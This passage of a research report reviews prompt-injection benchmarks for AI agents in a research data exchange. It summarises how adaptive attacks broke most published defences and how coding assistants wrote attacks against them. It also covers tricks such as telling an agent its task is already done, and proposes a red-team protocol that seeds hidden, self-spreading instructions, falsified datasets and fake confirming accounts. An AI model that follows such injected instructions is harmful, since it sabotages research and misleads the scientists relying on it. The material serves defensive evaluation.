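| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 0% | 100% |

These rates are much lower than in most of the other fields. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, succeeded 55.7% of the time across all 14 fields. A likely reason is the kind of harm tested. Chen and colleagues found that agents resist openly dangerous content better than harm that builds up through ordinary-looking steps, and developers train models especially hard to refuse help with weapons. That training would not cover an instruction to drop three inconvenient rows from a battery dataset, so the table probably understates how easily an attacker could sabotage research.

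The zeros for Claude also come from attacks tuned to a different company's model. The same attacks transferred better to GPT and Gemini models than to Claude. An attacker targeting a laboratory that runs Claude would tune the attack to Claude.

Neither TAMAS nor DecodingTrust-Agent's research tasks cover corrupted review, Sybil identities, wasted computing and instrument time, or poisoned datasets, although TAMAS comes close to the last with an agent that produces false output. The colluders in TAMAS belong to one team, whereas those on an exchange would belong to different laboratories. Both benchmarks also stop when the attacked system finishes its task, so they can't measure recall or spread through an exchange. Other tests fill only some of these gaps. TaskBound, the proposed supercomputing benchmark, has no results yet, and Microsoft gave no success rates for most of the attacks in its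 live test.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Developers can tune a defence to block every attack on a public list, but a real attacker can study the finished defence and look for an attack that isn't on the list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. Their automated search repeatedly proposed attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, and revised the best ones. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

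| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the input with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
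| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 2% of the time on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. People did even better than the automated attacks. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence they faced. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% and people succeeded in all.

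Other teams found similar results. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports breaking all eight defences it examined. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak on other datasets and attacks. Adaptive attacks may also no longer take much expertise. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50% to 60%.

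The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were all designed either to make a model resist attacks or to detect them. Unlike CaMeL and typed records, none limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on filters and training, but they don't show that limits on permissions fail. Those limits need separate adaptive tests, in which the attacker looks for a tool, approval or field that the designers overlooked.

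### Can more training examples make an agent easier to hijack?

If fixed attacks are too weak, developers can generate thousands of new ones and train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that agents in the *PIPETTE* study were easier to hijack after being retrained on a larger set of attacks.

He and colleagues compared two programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Yin, Geng and colleagues developed PISmith to test defences (*PISmith*, 2026). Both programs attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, and tested both copies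 against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most successful kind hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11.

Their explanation is that many of the attacks were repeats. An attack generator earns a reward each time it hijacks the agent. Once it finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, the easiest way to earn more reward is to reuse the trick on other tasks. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. An agent trained on many versions of one trick learns to resist it but remains vulnerable to others.

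To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a small set of strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their generator, which gets a bonus for successful attacks that use a new strategy, reached about 0.60.

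The explanation is plausible, but the main result is weaker than it sounds. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the copy trained on the smaller collection, not easier than an untrained model. The researchers repeated the comparison with another training method and another small model, and PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But outside the 19-to-11 case, the gaps were only one or two tasks out of 40. The collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. A cleaner experiment would use one program's collection and vary how many repeats the agent trains on.

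Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models in Zorz's account, which were trained with *PIPETTE*'s full method. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks tested, which were hard cases where simple attacks had already worked against an undefended model.

### What a perfect score proves

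The provenance audit for poisoned datasets let no attack fully succeed in 150 runs. The formula for clean spot checks also gives the highest true success rate, p, that n independent runs without a success leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 150 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 2.0%. For the DecodingTrust-Agent results with no successes in 125 research attacks, the bound is 2.4%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. These differences matter because attackers can easily post many times. At a true rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

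Related runs prove less. The 150 audited runs used ten poisoned datasets, with three agents analysing each one five times. Five runs of the same agent on the same file will often end the same way. If groups of m runs have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs, the same correction that Kohli applied to panels of judges. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 150 runs count as 50, and the plausible rate rises to 5.8%. If all five repeats always agreed, there would be 30 independent runs and a limit of 9.5%. In the worst case, where the dataset alone decides the outcome, there are only ten, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

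These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Meta SecAlign's 2% was a sound estimate for a fixed list of attacks, but it didn't apply when attackers wrote new ones.

### A combined test for a small exchange

An exchange that can stop hidden instructions, false results and fake accounts separately could still fail when an attacker combines them. For example, a ring of fake accounts could help a false dataset pass the provenance audit by posting other datasets that agree with it. The protocol below tests all three threats together on a private copy of an exchange with about a dozen agents. The protocol is new and nobody has run it, although many of its parts come from published work.

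| Step | What the testers do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Fix the tools, permissions, network access, attacker and failure limits in advance | Attacker's knowledge and attempts follow He and colleagues; the rest is new |
| 2. Close the environment | Try every route out, keep logs and name who can stop the test | Siddik |
| 3. Use dummies | Replace passwords and instruments with harmless copies that record any use | New |
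| 4. Measure normal research | Set a problem whose answer only the testers know, and run it with open sharing, contained sharing and no sharing | Comparison with no sharing follows Schmidgall and Moor; the rest is new |
| 5. Seed instructions | Hide requests to use a dummy, some of which also ask the reader to pass them on | *Share-Borne AI Virus*; the dummies are new |
| 6. Seed false results | Change values in some datasets without adding instructions | Gyevnár and colleagues |
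| 7. Add a ring | Register accounts that confirm the false results and report that true ones failed to replicate | False confirmation follows Microsoft Research; the rest is new |
| 8. Let the attackers adapt | Show them the defence and let people and programs revise the attacks | Nasr and colleagues |
| 9. Order a recall | Announce which results were false and count how many descendants the exchange finds | New |

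Switching each of the three attacks on or off gives eight conditions, including one with no attack. The condition with no attack shows how many honest contributions the exchange blocks and how much performance it loses. The other seven show which defences fail only when attacks are combined. Testers should also check agents' private memories after the recall.

Each complete run of the exchange should count as one test, because the agents in it read one another's work and their results aren't independent. Between runs, the testers should wipe the agents' memories and change the research problem, the false values and the accounts. By the formula above, 59 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 5%. Doing that in all eight conditions would take 472 runs. A small exchange could instead run each single attack and each pair a few times to find obvious weaknesses,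 and run all three attacks together 59 times.

The attackers should start their search from scratch in each of the 59 runs, with the same number of revisions each time. If they instead found one attack and repeated it 59 times, a perfect score would show only that this attack doesn't work.
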